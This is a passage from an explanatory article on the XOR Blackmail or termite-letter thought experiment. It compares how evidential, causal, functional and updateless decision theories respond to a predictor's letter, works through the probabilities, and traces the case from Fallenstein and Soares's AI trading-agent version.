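# Evidential blackmail: should an agent act on what a threat or an offer is evidence for?

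## What kind of message raises the problem?

The termite letter, better known as XOR Blackmail, is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. A homeowner receives an honest letter asking for money. Paying would be good evidence that her house is sound, and refusing would be good evidence that termites are eating it, but neither act affects whether the house has termites. Philosophers use the case to test two standard accounts of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news, so she should pay. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects, so she should keep her money.

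### The termite letter

Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe this case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. She doesn't know whether the rumor is true, but a predictor, meaning someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, has found out. The predictor is greedy and accurate, and has a strong reputation for honesty. The predictor writes her a letter explaining that it will be sent if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the rumor is false and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumor is true and she will not pay. The predictor then forecasts what she would do on receiving the letter, finds that the condition holds, and sends it. The homeowner receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

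"XOR" is logicians' abbreviation for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. If the forecast is accurate, there are four possibilities, and the sender posts the letter in two of them.

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter | Letter |
| No termites | Letter | No letter |

Anyone who receives the letter therefore either pays and has a sound house or refuses and has an infested one. Once she knows whether she will pay, she can work out whether her house is infested.

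The homeowner can believe the rule in the letter because the sender is honest. Her choice is evidence about the termites only because the sender is also accurate; if the forecasts were no better than coin tosses, her paying would indicate nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the sender infallible to keep the exposition simple, and remark that substituting a fallible one is a trivial exercise.

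The sender threatens nothing. Any termites were there before the letter, the sender did not put them there, and the sender will not retaliate if the homeowner refuses to pay. The $1,000 buys neither an exterminator nor the sender's knowledge of the house. Complying with a real threat at least prevents the harm the sender would otherwise cause. Here, as Soares and Levinstein point out, being willing to pay only affects the circumstances in which the sender sends the letter.

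Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written on the case, objects to the name XOR Blackmail because the case is not what people normally mean by blackmail. Someone who hears the word may refuse because they have resolved never to reward extortion, but the letter contains no extortion, so any reason to refuse must be a different one.

### Good news and good effects

EDT and CDT both start from expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and in these cases it can be measured in dollars. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as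 well not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely.

Conditional probability is the obvious way to include that dependence. The probability of a state S given an act A, written Pr(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A, provided the probability of A is above zero. It measures what A indicates about S, and A can be evidence about S without affecting it. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. Heads is now more likely on the next toss, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

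Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both theories in a shared notation, which isolates the one place where they differ. In a slightly condensed form, let K be a full description of the things the act cannot influence, and let u(K, A) be the utility the agent should expect from doing A if K is how things stand. Adding over every possible K:

EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K | A) × u(K, A)

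CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(K) × u(K, A)

Under EDT the agent weights each K by its probability given that she does A, so the weights can differ between acts. Under CDT she uses the same weights for every act, because by definition her acts can't alter K. The two formulas agree when an act is evidence only about things it influences, as when studying is evidence that she will pass.

Newcomb's problem is the classic case in which they disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares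 use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes one box. Under CDT, she assigns the same probability q to the $1,000,000 being in the box whichever act she is considering. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she takes both.

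Like the money in the opaque box, the termites are either already there or not, and the homeowner's choice can't change that. A homeowner who follows EDT judges paying by the probability of an infestation given that she has the letter and pays. If the sender is infallible, that probability is zero. A homeowner who follows CDT uses the same probability of infestation whether she pays or not, so the only difference she sees is that paying costs $1,000.

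### Why Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion were not enough

The complaint against EDT is older than the letter. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis accused it of "an irrational policy of managing the news", by which he meant choosing an act because it indicates good facts that it does not bring about. He added that, under the theory, the ostrich is rational. That image can mislead, because an agent following EDT will not swallow a pill that makes everything look fine, as Isaacs and Levinstein grant to Arif Ahmed, a defender of the theory. But she will pay for an act whose only merit is what it would lead her to believe.

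Lewis had Newcomb's problem in mind, but it is an awkward example. People disagree about the right answer. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one. Those who favor one box point out that one-boxers leave richer, and causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Isaacs and Levinstein add that an agent can take one box for quite different reasons. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of her decision algorithm that has the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. FDT also favors one box, without treating the choice as news. So taking one box does not by itself show that an agent is managing the news.

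For decades the other standard example was the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion causes a love of smoking and, almost always, a fatal cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An agent following CDT smokes, while an agent following EDT is usually said to abstain because smoking would be evidence of the lesion.

That verdict on EDT assumes that the agent doesn't know what she wants. The lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. If she can tell that she loves smoking, she already has that evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette adds none. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defense, after the felt urge or "tickle", and credit it to Ellery Eells. Yudkowsky and Soares, who themselves oppose EDT, raise another objection. In a population of agents who all follow EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. For the agent's statistics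 to be accurate, she must live among people who decide differently from her, and she must be unaware of both that fact and her own desires. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

### How the case developed

The letter came from the same dissatisfaction. In *Exploiting EDT*, a forum post of 10 November, Benya Fallenstein (2014) wrote of having long been uncomfortable with the smoking lesion as the case against EDT. Fallenstein argued that an AI system would know its own utility function, and therefore whether it valued smoking, and would act correctly once it took that into account. Fallenstein and Nate Soares had found a replacement, the letter, that does not depend on the agent being ignorant of its own utility function.

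Its agent is a program that trades on the stock market. The agent has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumors. It sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force the executive out, and expects to lose $150,000,000 if that happens. An AI researcher can read the agent's source code, is known to predict such systems extremely well, and can find out whether there is a scandal. Selling the information would bring in little, because a scandal is so unlikely. Instead, the researcher predicts whether the agent would pay $100,000,000 if asked, and sends an e-mail asking for the money only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. The e-mail describes the whole procedure but doesn't reveal which of the two conditions holds.

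The structure came from an earlier thought experiment of Fallenstein's, in which a near-perfect predictor wakes a sleeper in 2100 and hands over a button that brings death by torture. Either humanity has flourished and the predictor expected the sleeper to press the button, or humanity has wiped itself out and the predictor expected the sleeper not to. Pressing the button would be strong evidence that humanity has flourished, but it would have no effect on whether it has.

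Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, originally named the trading case the Evidential Blackmail problem. Their technical report is the long version of a paper for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, which is why later writers date the case to 2015. They wanted a precise account of what it means for a machine to identify the best available decision, and they used the case to show that EDT does not supply one. They argued that the agent's choice has no bearing on whether there is a scandal, so paying needlessly loses $100,000,000 whether or not there is one.

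The 2017 workshop paper by Soares and Levinstein introduced the termites and reduced the demand from two thirds of the possible loss to a thousandth of it. According to a footnote, the paper drops the smoking lesion because that problem requires an agent who is uncertain of her own desires, and because the letter is immune to the tickle defense. The letter is immune because the sender writes only to homeowners who would pay and have no termites, or who would refuse and do have them. A recipient's choice therefore correlates with the state of her house even if she knows exactly what she wants and how she reasons. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *New paper* (2017), its announcement of the workshop paper, the institute said that the letter identifies the failure of EDT more exactly than past problems had.

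Levinstein and Soares published the revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. The workshop abstract referred to "fatal counterexamples" to both EDT and CDT, but the journal abstract omits the word "fatal". Levinstein, writing with Isaacs, still counts the letter as support for Lewis's charge, though he prefers a newer case in which the agent needs to predict only himself and there is no exotic forecaster.

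### Three ways to ignore the evidence

The natural advice to the homeowner is to ignore the letter, which can mean at least three things. She keeps the $1,000 on every reading, but the readings differ in what she believes afterwards and in how she would act in other cases.

She might decide not to treat the letter as evidence, throw it away, and go on thinking an infestation exactly as likely as the rumor had made it. This would be reasonable if the sender were a crank, but it is hard to justify when the sender is known to be honest and accurate, since the rule for sending the letter links it to the termites. A homeowner who is certain that she refuses such requests can infer from the letter that she has an infestation, and she loses that warning if she throws it away unread. An agent can also arrange in advance to avoid such messages. In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski wrote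 that an agent following EDT, if it foresaw the researcher's scheme, would send the e-mails straight to its spam folder and block the calls. The agent would pay if it read the request, so it does better to make sure that it never reads one.

Alternatively, she might believe the message but give no weight to what her own choice indicates. She accepts the rule stated in the letter and revises her opinion of the house, perhaps drastically, but she does not revise it again depending on whether she imagines paying or refusing. In the notation above, she uses the probability of K given the letter for both acts, whereas an agent following EDT would use the probability of K given the letter and the act. This is how CDT leads to refusal. She may be nearly sure that she has termites, and may call an exterminator that afternoon, but still see no point in paying the sender.

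Alternatively, she might choose as if the message had not yet arrived. She would pick a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to everything she might observe. She picks the one that is best by the probabilities she held when she had only the rumor to go on, and then follows it. Philosophers call this updateless choice, because updating means revising probabilities in light of an observation. It differs from binning the letter, though the two are easily confused because both use the old probability of termites. A policy can say what to do if the letter arrives, so she can make full use of the warning by following the policy "if such a letter comes, call the exterminator and do not pay." She uses the old probabilities to compare policies and need not pretend that they are still accurate for her house.

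The literature has been divided between the last two readings from the beginning. Soares and Levinstein attribute the homeowner's error to a spurious correlation, because she treats her payment as relevant to the termites when it is only a sign. Fallenstein, in a post about the sleeper and the button, blamed updating itself, and the post's title includes the phrase "the sin of updating when you can change whether you exist". On the first diagnosis, she can learn from the letter as long as she does not treat what her own payment would indicate as a reason to pay. On the second, she goes wrong as soon as she lets the letter's arrival change the probabilities she uses to choose, since whether it arrives depends partly on how she would respond to it.

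## How does the termite letter take money from an evidential reasoner?

Suppose the rumor is weak, and before any letter arrives the homeowner thinks there is a 1% chance that she has termites. The damage is still $1,000,000 and the demand is still $1,000. Assume for now that the sender never makes a mistake.

### With the letter in hand

Once the letter has come, a homeowner who follows EDT compares two expected losses:

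Pay: $1,000 + 0 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

Refuse: 1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000

She prefers to lose $1,000, so she pays. The 1% chance that the rumor is true doesn't affect this comparison, because an infallible sender's letter and her act together show whether she has termites. She would pay just as readily if the chance were one in a million.

A homeowner who is confident that she always pays when she gets such a letter can infer that her house has no termites as soon as one arrives, before she spends anything. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she still pays, because refusing would mean that she has termites. This holds however unlikely she thinks she is to refuse, as long as she does not rule it out entirely.

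### Before any letter

Suppose there are 1,000 such homeowners, each with her own 1% rumor, and ten of their houses have termites. The sender writes to the 990 homeowners without termites if all 1,000 are payers, and to the ten with termites if all 1,000 are refusers.

| | If all would pay | If all would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Letters | 990 | 10 |
| Termite damage | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
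| Payments to the sender | $990,000 | $0 |
| Average loss per homeowner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

For a single homeowner the sums are:

Payer: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuser: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Payers end up $990 worse off than refusers on average, and the sender gets the whole difference. Yet among people who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. That comparison leaves out the ten payers who have termites, who lose as much as the ten refusers with termites but never get a letter. The homeowner makes the same comparison when she conditions on having the letter.

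In the lecture notes *XOR Blackmail*, Melas Kyriazi (2023) does the calculation with smaller numbers, using a 10% chance of termites, $100 of damage and a demand for $10. A payer's expected loss is $19 and a refuser's is $10. Melas Kyriazi then conditions on receiving the letter, and the payer's expected loss drops to $10, because a payer who receives the letter has no termites. By the same reasoning, a refuser who receives the letter has termites and loses $100.

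The calculation made before the letter arrives is also evidential, because it uses the probability of termites given that the homeowner is a payer or given that she is a refuser. At that stage both probabilities equal the rumor's 1%, so a homeowner who follows EDT would agree that she would do better as a refuser. She changes her mind when the letter arrives. Philosophers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the change makes her irrational.

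If the sender is never wrong, a homeowner who receives the letter and pays has no termites, which may seem to mean that she can get rid of termites by paying. An anonymous correspondent raised a worry of this kind in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), and wanted to see the case worked from the start, with explicit probabilities, to check that a change of strategy could leave the chance of termites unchanged.

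Nate Soares replied that the homeowner's choice determines only which situations bring the letter. If she is a payer, she gets it only when she has no termites, and if she is a refuser, only when she has them. The probability of termites is 1% either way. Being a payer therefore means that she gets the letter in 99% of cases instead of 1%, and she loses $1,000 each time it comes.

### The trading agent's losses

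The stakes in Evidential Blackmail, the original version, make the damage much easier to see. With the e-mail in front of it, a trading agent that follows EDT compares losing the $100 million that the researcher demands with losing $150 million in the scandal, and it pays. Before any e-mail, when the chance of a scandal is only 0.4%, the expected losses are:

Payer: 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million

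Refuser: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The homeowner's habit of paying raised her expected loss by about a tenth. The trading agent's habit multiplies its expected loss by 167, because the demand is two thirds of the possible loss and the e-mail comes in 99.6% of cases. Soares and Fallenstein stress that the researcher collects in the likely case, when nothing is wrong with the company.

Selling the information would bring in far less than the e-mail scheme. Even if a timely warning let the agent avoid the whole $150 million loss, it would be worth only $0.6 million on average, compared with $99.6 million from the scheme.

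### When the sender makes mistakes

Nobody predicts people perfectly, so it matters how much the case depends on the sender doing so. Let p be the probability of termites before the letter arrives, and let r be the probability that the sender correctly predicts what the homeowner would do. Assume that r is the same for payers and refusers, whether or not they have termites, and that the sender still knows for certain which houses have them.

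A refuser with termites gets a letter if the sender predicts her correctly, which has probability r. A refuser without termites gets one only if the sender takes her for a payer, which has probability 1 − r. For a payer the two are the other way round. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives:

Pr(termites | letter, refuse) = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

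Pr(termites | letter, pay) = p × (1 − r) / [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r]

The letter multiplies a refuser's odds of having termites by r / (1 − r), where r is how often the sender is right, and divides a payer's odds by the same number. If r is 99%, that number is 99. The homeowner's odds of having termites were 1 to 99 before the letter. If she refuses to pay, they become 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If she pays, they become 1 to 9,801, a chance of about 0.01%.

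She therefore expects to lose $500,000 if she refuses. She pays because she then expects to lose only about $1,102, which is the $1,000 payment plus $102 for the small remaining chance of termites.

Under EDT, she should pay when the gap between the two probabilities, multiplied by the damage, exceeds the demand. Here the demand is a thousandth of the damage, so any gap above a tenth of a percentage point is enough. This table gives the gap at various levels of accuracy and the largest demand she would pay at each.

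| Sender's accuracy | Chance of termites if she refuses | Chance of termites if she pays | Most she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | $0 |
| 51% | 1.04% | 0.96% | $792 |
| 60% | 1.49% | 0.67% | about $8,200 |
| 90% | 8.33% | 0.11% | about $82,200 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.01% | about $499,900 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 |

She begins to pay $1,000 somewhere between 51% and 60%, and a short approximation shows where. When r is close to one half, r / (1 − r) is about 1 + 4(r − ½). A small proportional change in the odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times that proportion. Refusing moves the probability up by this much and paying moves it down by this much, so the gap is about 8p(1 − p)(r − ½). Setting the gap equal to 0.001, with p at 1%, gives:

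8 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (r − ½) = 0.001

so r is about 51.3%. The exact formulas give the same figure. A sender only slightly better than a coin toss could get the money.

In the MIRI exchange, Soares said that the case still works if the sender is right 99% of the time, and probably even 51% of the time if termites cost enough more than the payment. He was right on both counts, but if the rumor has a 1% chance of being true, a sender who is right 51% of the time would have to ask for less than $792.

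The chance of termites matters again if the sender is fallible. If that chance were only 0.1%, the sender would need to be right about 62% of the time to get the $1,000. When termites are that rare, a refuser who gets a letter can more easily attribute it to a wrong prediction.

The trading agent is much harder to exploit. If the researcher is right 99% of the time, an agent that gets the e-mail and refuses should put the chance of a scandal at about 28%, for an expected loss of roughly $43 million. If it pays, it loses at least $100 million. So an agent following EDT would refuse unless the researcher were right at least about 99.8% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein make their researcher a perfect predictor "for simplicity", but with those stakes the argument needs a nearly perfect one. The termite letter avoids this weakness by asking for only a thousandth of the possible loss.

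Mistakes by the sender never make it profitable to be a payer. A refuser's expected loss is $10,000 whatever r is, because she pays nothing and the letters don't affect whether she has termites. A payer has the same expected loss from termites, plus $1,000 for each letter she receives. With a 99% sender, she receives a letter with probability 98.02%, so her total expected loss is about $10,980. With a sender who only just clears the threshold, she receives a letter a little over half the time, and paying adds about $513 to her expected loss.

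### What the sender gains

All the sender's income comes from people with termite-free houses who would pay. An infallible sender collects $990,000 from 1,000 payers but nothing from 1,000 refusers. The sender also has to post letters to the ten refusers who have termites, which gives them a free warning. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor who knows that someone follows EDT can reliably take money from them. A predictor has no financial reason to target someone known to refuse.

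To get paid, the sender must also be willing to write to refusers who have termites, even though those letters earn nothing, because this willingness is what makes refusing evidence of termites. Suppose the sender wrote only to payers with sound houses, and the homeowner knew this. Any letter would then mean that her house was sound, whether or not she went on to pay. A refusal would show only that the sender had misjudged her, so under EDT she would keep her money.

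A greedy sender could also demand far more than $1,000. An evidential reasoner would pay an infallible sender anything short of the full $1,000,000, and would pay a sender who is 99% reliable up to almost half of that. The demand for only $1,000 makes the case persuasive to readers.

An infallible sender earns the most from homeowners who are unlikely to have termites, because the sender can collect only when there are none. If p is the probability of termites, the sender earns an average of (1 − p) × $1,000 from each homeowner who would pay on receiving the letter. That is $990 if p is 1% and $500 if p is 50%. If the sender is fallible, the rarer the disaster, the more accurate the predictions must be before the homeowner will pay.

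### Why it is not an unlimited money pump

A money pump, in the usual sense, is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that returns her to where she began with less money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and repeat the cycle forever. The termite letter works differently because paying also makes the homeowner more confident that her house is sound, so she has less reason to pay if another letter arrives.

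After one payment to an infallible sender, she is certain that she has no termites, so a second letter about the same termites would not make her pay. With a 99% accurate sender, some doubt remains. The formulas above give her odds after each letter, provided that the sender's mistakes on different letters are independent and no new termites move in. After the first payment, her odds of having termites are 1 to 9,801. If a second letter comes, refusing would raise them to 1 to 99, an expected loss of $10,000, so she pays another $1,000. That lowers the odds to about 1 to 970,000. If a third letter comes, refusing would raise the chance of termites to only 0.01%, an expected loss of $102, so she refuses. The sender has made $2,000 and can make no more from the house at $1,000 a letter.

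To continue, the sender needs something else for her to worry about, such as the roof, the drains or a lump she hasn't had examined. Each time it has to be something the sender can find out and she can't, and bad enough to justify the demand. No single payment can exceed the damage she fears, but the payments add up as long as she keeps reading the letters. Suppose she has a hundred separate worries, each with a 1% chance of being justified and a possible loss of $1,000,000. An infallible sender asking for $1,000 each time would take $99,000 from her on average. She would also suffer one of the hundred disasters on average, the same number as a neighbor who never paid.

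## How do other decision procedures come to refuse?

A homeowner who follows CDT, FDT or updateless choice keeps her $1,000, but the calculation differs for each. Yudkowsky and Soares write the theories out as algorithms, which makes the calculations easier to compare. The agent starts with a model of the world. For each option, she alters the model to show how things would stand if she took that option, and they call the result a hypothetical. She then takes the option whose hypothetical has the highest expected utility. The theories differ in what the model contains and how she alters it.

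Under EDT, the homeowner's model is a set of probabilities. She updates them on the letter, then builds the hypothetical for paying by updating again, as if she had just learned that she pays. In that hypothetical, there are no termites.

### Intervening on the act

Under CDT the model also includes a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Soares and Levinstein draw one for the letter, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods. An arrow runs from the infestation to the sender's decision to write, and another from that decision to the homeowner's act. Arrows also run to her payoff from the infestation and from her act, but none runs from her act to the infestation.

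To build a hypothetical she performs an intervention, which Pearl writes as do(act = pay). She cuts every arrow leading into the act, sets the act to "pay", and recalculates only what lies downstream of it. If V is her payoff and E stands for expected value, the rule is:

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[V | do(act = a), letter]

Once she has cut the arrows, her act carries no information about what led to it. The infestation is not downstream of the act, so it keeps whatever probability it had after she read the letter. Call that probability q. Her expected losses are:

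Pay: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refuse: q × $1,000,000

The value of q depends on what she expected of herself. Suppose the rumor has a 1% chance of being true, the sender is infallible, and before the letter came she gave probability c to being someone who would pay. If her disposition has nothing to do with the state of her house, Bayes' rule gives:

q = 0.01 × (1 − c) / [0.01 × (1 − c) + 0.99 × c]

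If she thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse, the letter leaves q at 1%. If she thought she had only a 1% chance of paying, q rises to 50%, and if she was certain she would refuse, it rises to 100%. Her expected loss from termites is $10,000 in the first case and $1,000,000 in the last, but refusing is $1,000 cheaper in every case.

CDT does not always give such a steady answer. In Death in Damascus, the problem that gave Soares and Levinstein's paper its title, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will go there to collect her. The more confident she is that she will be in one city, the better the other looks. The homeowner does not have this problem, because growing more confident that she will refuse makes her more pessimistic about her house but never makes paying more attractive.

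Her reasoning applies a principle that *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a blog essay defending FDT, calls Statewise Dominance. Suppose the possibilities are divided in some way that the agent's act cannot causally affect. If one act is at least as good as another in every division, and better in at least one, she should prefer it. Refusing saves her $1,000 whether or not there are termites. Anyone who follows EDT has to reject the principle.

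If the sender is infallible, nobody ever holds the letter, has termites and pays, yet the agent includes that case when she works out what paying would cost. In the exchange that MIRI published, Nate Soares denies that considering an impossible case is a defect in itself. An agent whose behavior is fully determined will do only one thing, so she cannot compare options without imagining something that won't happen. In his view, the theories disagree about which impossibilities she should imagine.

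### Intervening on the algorithm

Under FDT the homeowner also intervenes on a graph, but at a different place. She thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, her aims and the letter. To forecast her act, the sender must work out what that function returns. Her act and the forecast therefore match for the same reason that two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, to distinguish it from causation and mere correlation.

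Her graph accordingly has a node for the function's output, with arrows to her act and to the sender's prediction. The letter has two arrows coming in, one from the prediction and one from the infestation. In simplified notation, the rule is:

FDT: choose the output a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(letter) = a)]

In FDT's rule, the letter is the input to the function, whereas in CDT's rule it comes after the bar, as something the homeowner has learned and updates on. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent following FDT responds to an observation by changing which node she intervenes on. When the homeowner has the letter, she intervenes on what her algorithm returns when it receives the letter. If she had received a gas bill instead, she would intervene on what it returns when it receives a gas bill. She doesn't use the letter's arrival to revise the probability of termites in this calculation.

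Setting the decision algorithm's output to "pay" changes the prediction, and so changes whether a letter comes. It doesn't change the probability of termites, which is 1% under either output, because the infestation doesn't depend on the algorithm or on a prediction of it. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000, so setting the output does change whether the money is there, and an agent who follows FDT takes one box.

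This table compares the losses that she imagines under the two theories, assuming an infallible sender.

| What she imagines | Loss with termites | Loss without termites |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: she pays, with the letter in hand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT: she refuses, with the letter in hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| FDT: her algorithm returns "pay" | $1,000,000 (no letter comes) | $1,000 |
| FDT: her algorithm returns "refuse" | $1,000,000 | $0 (no letter comes) |

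In Soares and Levinstein's account of FDT, the homeowner reasons that paying when she has termites would cost her a million and a thousand dollars. That is CDT's figure, because CDT holds the letter fixed while varying her act. Under FDT, if her algorithm returned "pay" and she had termites, the sender would not send the letter, so she would not pay the thousand. Soares leaves out the extra thousand in the MIRI exchange. Refusing is still better, but only because of the case without termites.

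### Choosing between policies

Updateless choice does not need a graph of this kind. The homeowner lists the policies open to her and values each one by the probabilities she held before any message:

Value of a policy = Σ Pr(w) × u(w, policy)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and u(w, policy) is how well she does in w if she follows the policy. If the rumor has a 1% chance of being true, the policy of refusing does $990 better, so she selects it. When the letter comes, she looks up what that policy prescribes.

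Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai uses an example to show that the theory can reproduce ordinary Bayesian reasoning, so an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white, and before each draw an AI has to state the probability that the ball will be red. If they don't put the balls back, the best policy, chosen before the first draw, is to state 5/10 for the first ball, then 4/9 for the second if the first was red and 5/9 if it was white. An agent that follows this policy states the same numbers as one that updates after every ball.

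The two methods agree there because the AI's answers don't affect which balls come out. If the agent's policy doesn't affect the probability of any observation, the sum above splits into separate parts, one for each observation. She can then find the best act for each part on its own, and it is the act she would have chosen by updating. The termite letter doesn't meet that condition, because it reaches 99% of payers and 1% of refusers. The homeowner therefore can't treat the probability of getting the letter as fixed when choosing a policy.

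Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies is more powerful than updating, because an agent who chooses policies can always select "do whatever updating would recommend" if that is the best policy, while an agent who updates cannot always follow the best policy. They don't consider this a complete theory, because the agent still needs a way to determine what would happen if she had a given policy.

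FDT and updateless choice give the same result here because only one message calls for a decision. The FDT rule above selects an output for a single observation, whereas an updateless agent selects a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also selects complete policies.

### Soares's four worlds

Soares presents the updateless argument to his correspondent by counting possible worlds, without a graph. There are four: letter and termites (LT), no letter and termites (NT), letter and no termites (LN), and no letter and no termites (NN). If the sender is accurate, only LT and NN are possible for someone who refuses, and only LN and NT for someone who pays. Soares claims that her only choice is which pair is consistent. Termites are equally likely in both pairs, so by paying she would only be spending $1,000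 to ensure that letters come when her house has no termites.

It is harder to say how the homeowner should reason once the letter has come, since she then knows that she is in neither NT nor NN. Soares's correspondent concluded that refusing is the best strategy at the start, but that paying is best for someone who has the letter. Soares denies that paying is best even then. He thinks the homeowner should leave the letter's arrival out of her reasoning, as if she were not yet sure that her situation is consistent.

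His reason is that, to forecast what she would do, the sender has to imagine her holding the letter in a house with no termites. If she would refuse, the imagined scene contradicts the sender's rule. An honest and accurate sender therefore won't write to her unless she has termites. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". He means that she never has to refuse a letter in a house without termites, because the sender won't send one that she would refuse.

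He regards this as the purpose of any decision procedure, and illustrates it with a case that has no predictor, in which an agent can take $1 or $100. She supposedly knows that she will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, which would mean a $1,000 visit to the emergency room. Under EDT she reasons that taking the $100 would leave her $900 down, so she takes the $1 and the supposed fact stays true, but under CDT or FDT she takes the $100 and it turns out to be false. So how an agent decides partly determines what someone can truthfully tell her about her future behavior.

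A follower of EDT could accept everything in the list of four worlds and still pay. Once she has the letter, she knows that the actual world is LT or LN, and paying is a sign that it is LN. Soares replies that her act has no effect on whether she has termites. But CDT already relies on that claim, and if she thought it was relevant, she could refuse without considering the four worlds. If she doesn't think it is relevant, the argument gives her a reason to refuse only if she also agrees to set aside the fact that a letter came, and she would need a separate reason to do that.

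### The button problem

In Fallenstein's case of the sleeper and the button, the sleeper wakes up with a button only if humanity has flourished and the predictor expects her to press it, or if humanity has wiped itself out and the predictor expects her not to. Pressing it means death by torture in Fallenstein's version, but the argument needs only a small penalty, so we can make it $1 instead.

Suppose humanity had an even chance of flourishing, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and a flourishing humanity is worth N dollars to her, while extinction is worth nothing. Fallenstein compares three rules.

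Under the naive Bayesian rule, she evaluates each policy by working out which worlds would have given her the button under that policy, then updating on having it. The probability that humanity flourished, given that she has the button, is 99% if her policy is to press and 1% if it is not to press.

The pseudo-Bayesian rule is an attempt to save updating by reinterpreting it. An agent who follows it keeps her original probabilities and rules out no worlds, but she assigns zero value to any world in which she does not have the button, treating such worlds as none of her concern.

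The updateless rule also keeps the original probabilities, and counts every world at its full value.

| Rule | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayesian | 0.99N − 1 | 0.01N | Press |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 0.495N − 0.5 | 0.005N | Press |
| Updateless | 0.5N − 0.5 | 0.5N | Don't press |

She presses the button under either of the first two rules if N is above about $1.02. She would give up a dollar, or her life in Fallenstein's version, for the sake of a history that was settled before she woke. She has a 50% chance of getting the button whatever her policy, so the pseudo-Bayesian values are exactly half the naive ones, and reinterpreting the update doesn't change her choice.

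Fallenstein also objects that the pseudo-Bayesian rule's advice can depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. With ordinary expected utility, by contrast, adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option is best. If the trading agent in Evidential Blackmail counts losses, paying scores 0.996 × −$100 million, or −$99.6 million, and refusing scores 0.004 × −$150 million, or −$0.6 million, so it refuses. If it starts with $1 billion and counts total wealth instead, paying scores 0.996 × $900 million, or about $896 million, and refusing scores 0.004 × $850 million, or $3.4 million, so it pays in the same situation.

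Another possible repair is to rule out a world only if the agent could not have received the button there under any policy. She might have received it in either world, so she would rule out neither and leave the button alone. Fallenstein rejects this as ad hoc, partly because the result could depend on which options the agent happens to consider.

Fallenstein concluded from these failures that agents should give up updating in general and choose policies, but the button problem doesn't require that. An agent who follows CDT updates on having the button, arrives at one probability that humanity flourished, and uses it for both acts. Whatever that probability is, pressing costs her $1, so she doesn't press. The first two rules go wrong by letting the same observation count differently for each option, so that an option is credited with the worlds in which the agent would be there to choose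 it. An agent can avoid this mistake by not updating, or by updating once and then intervening.

### Six procedures

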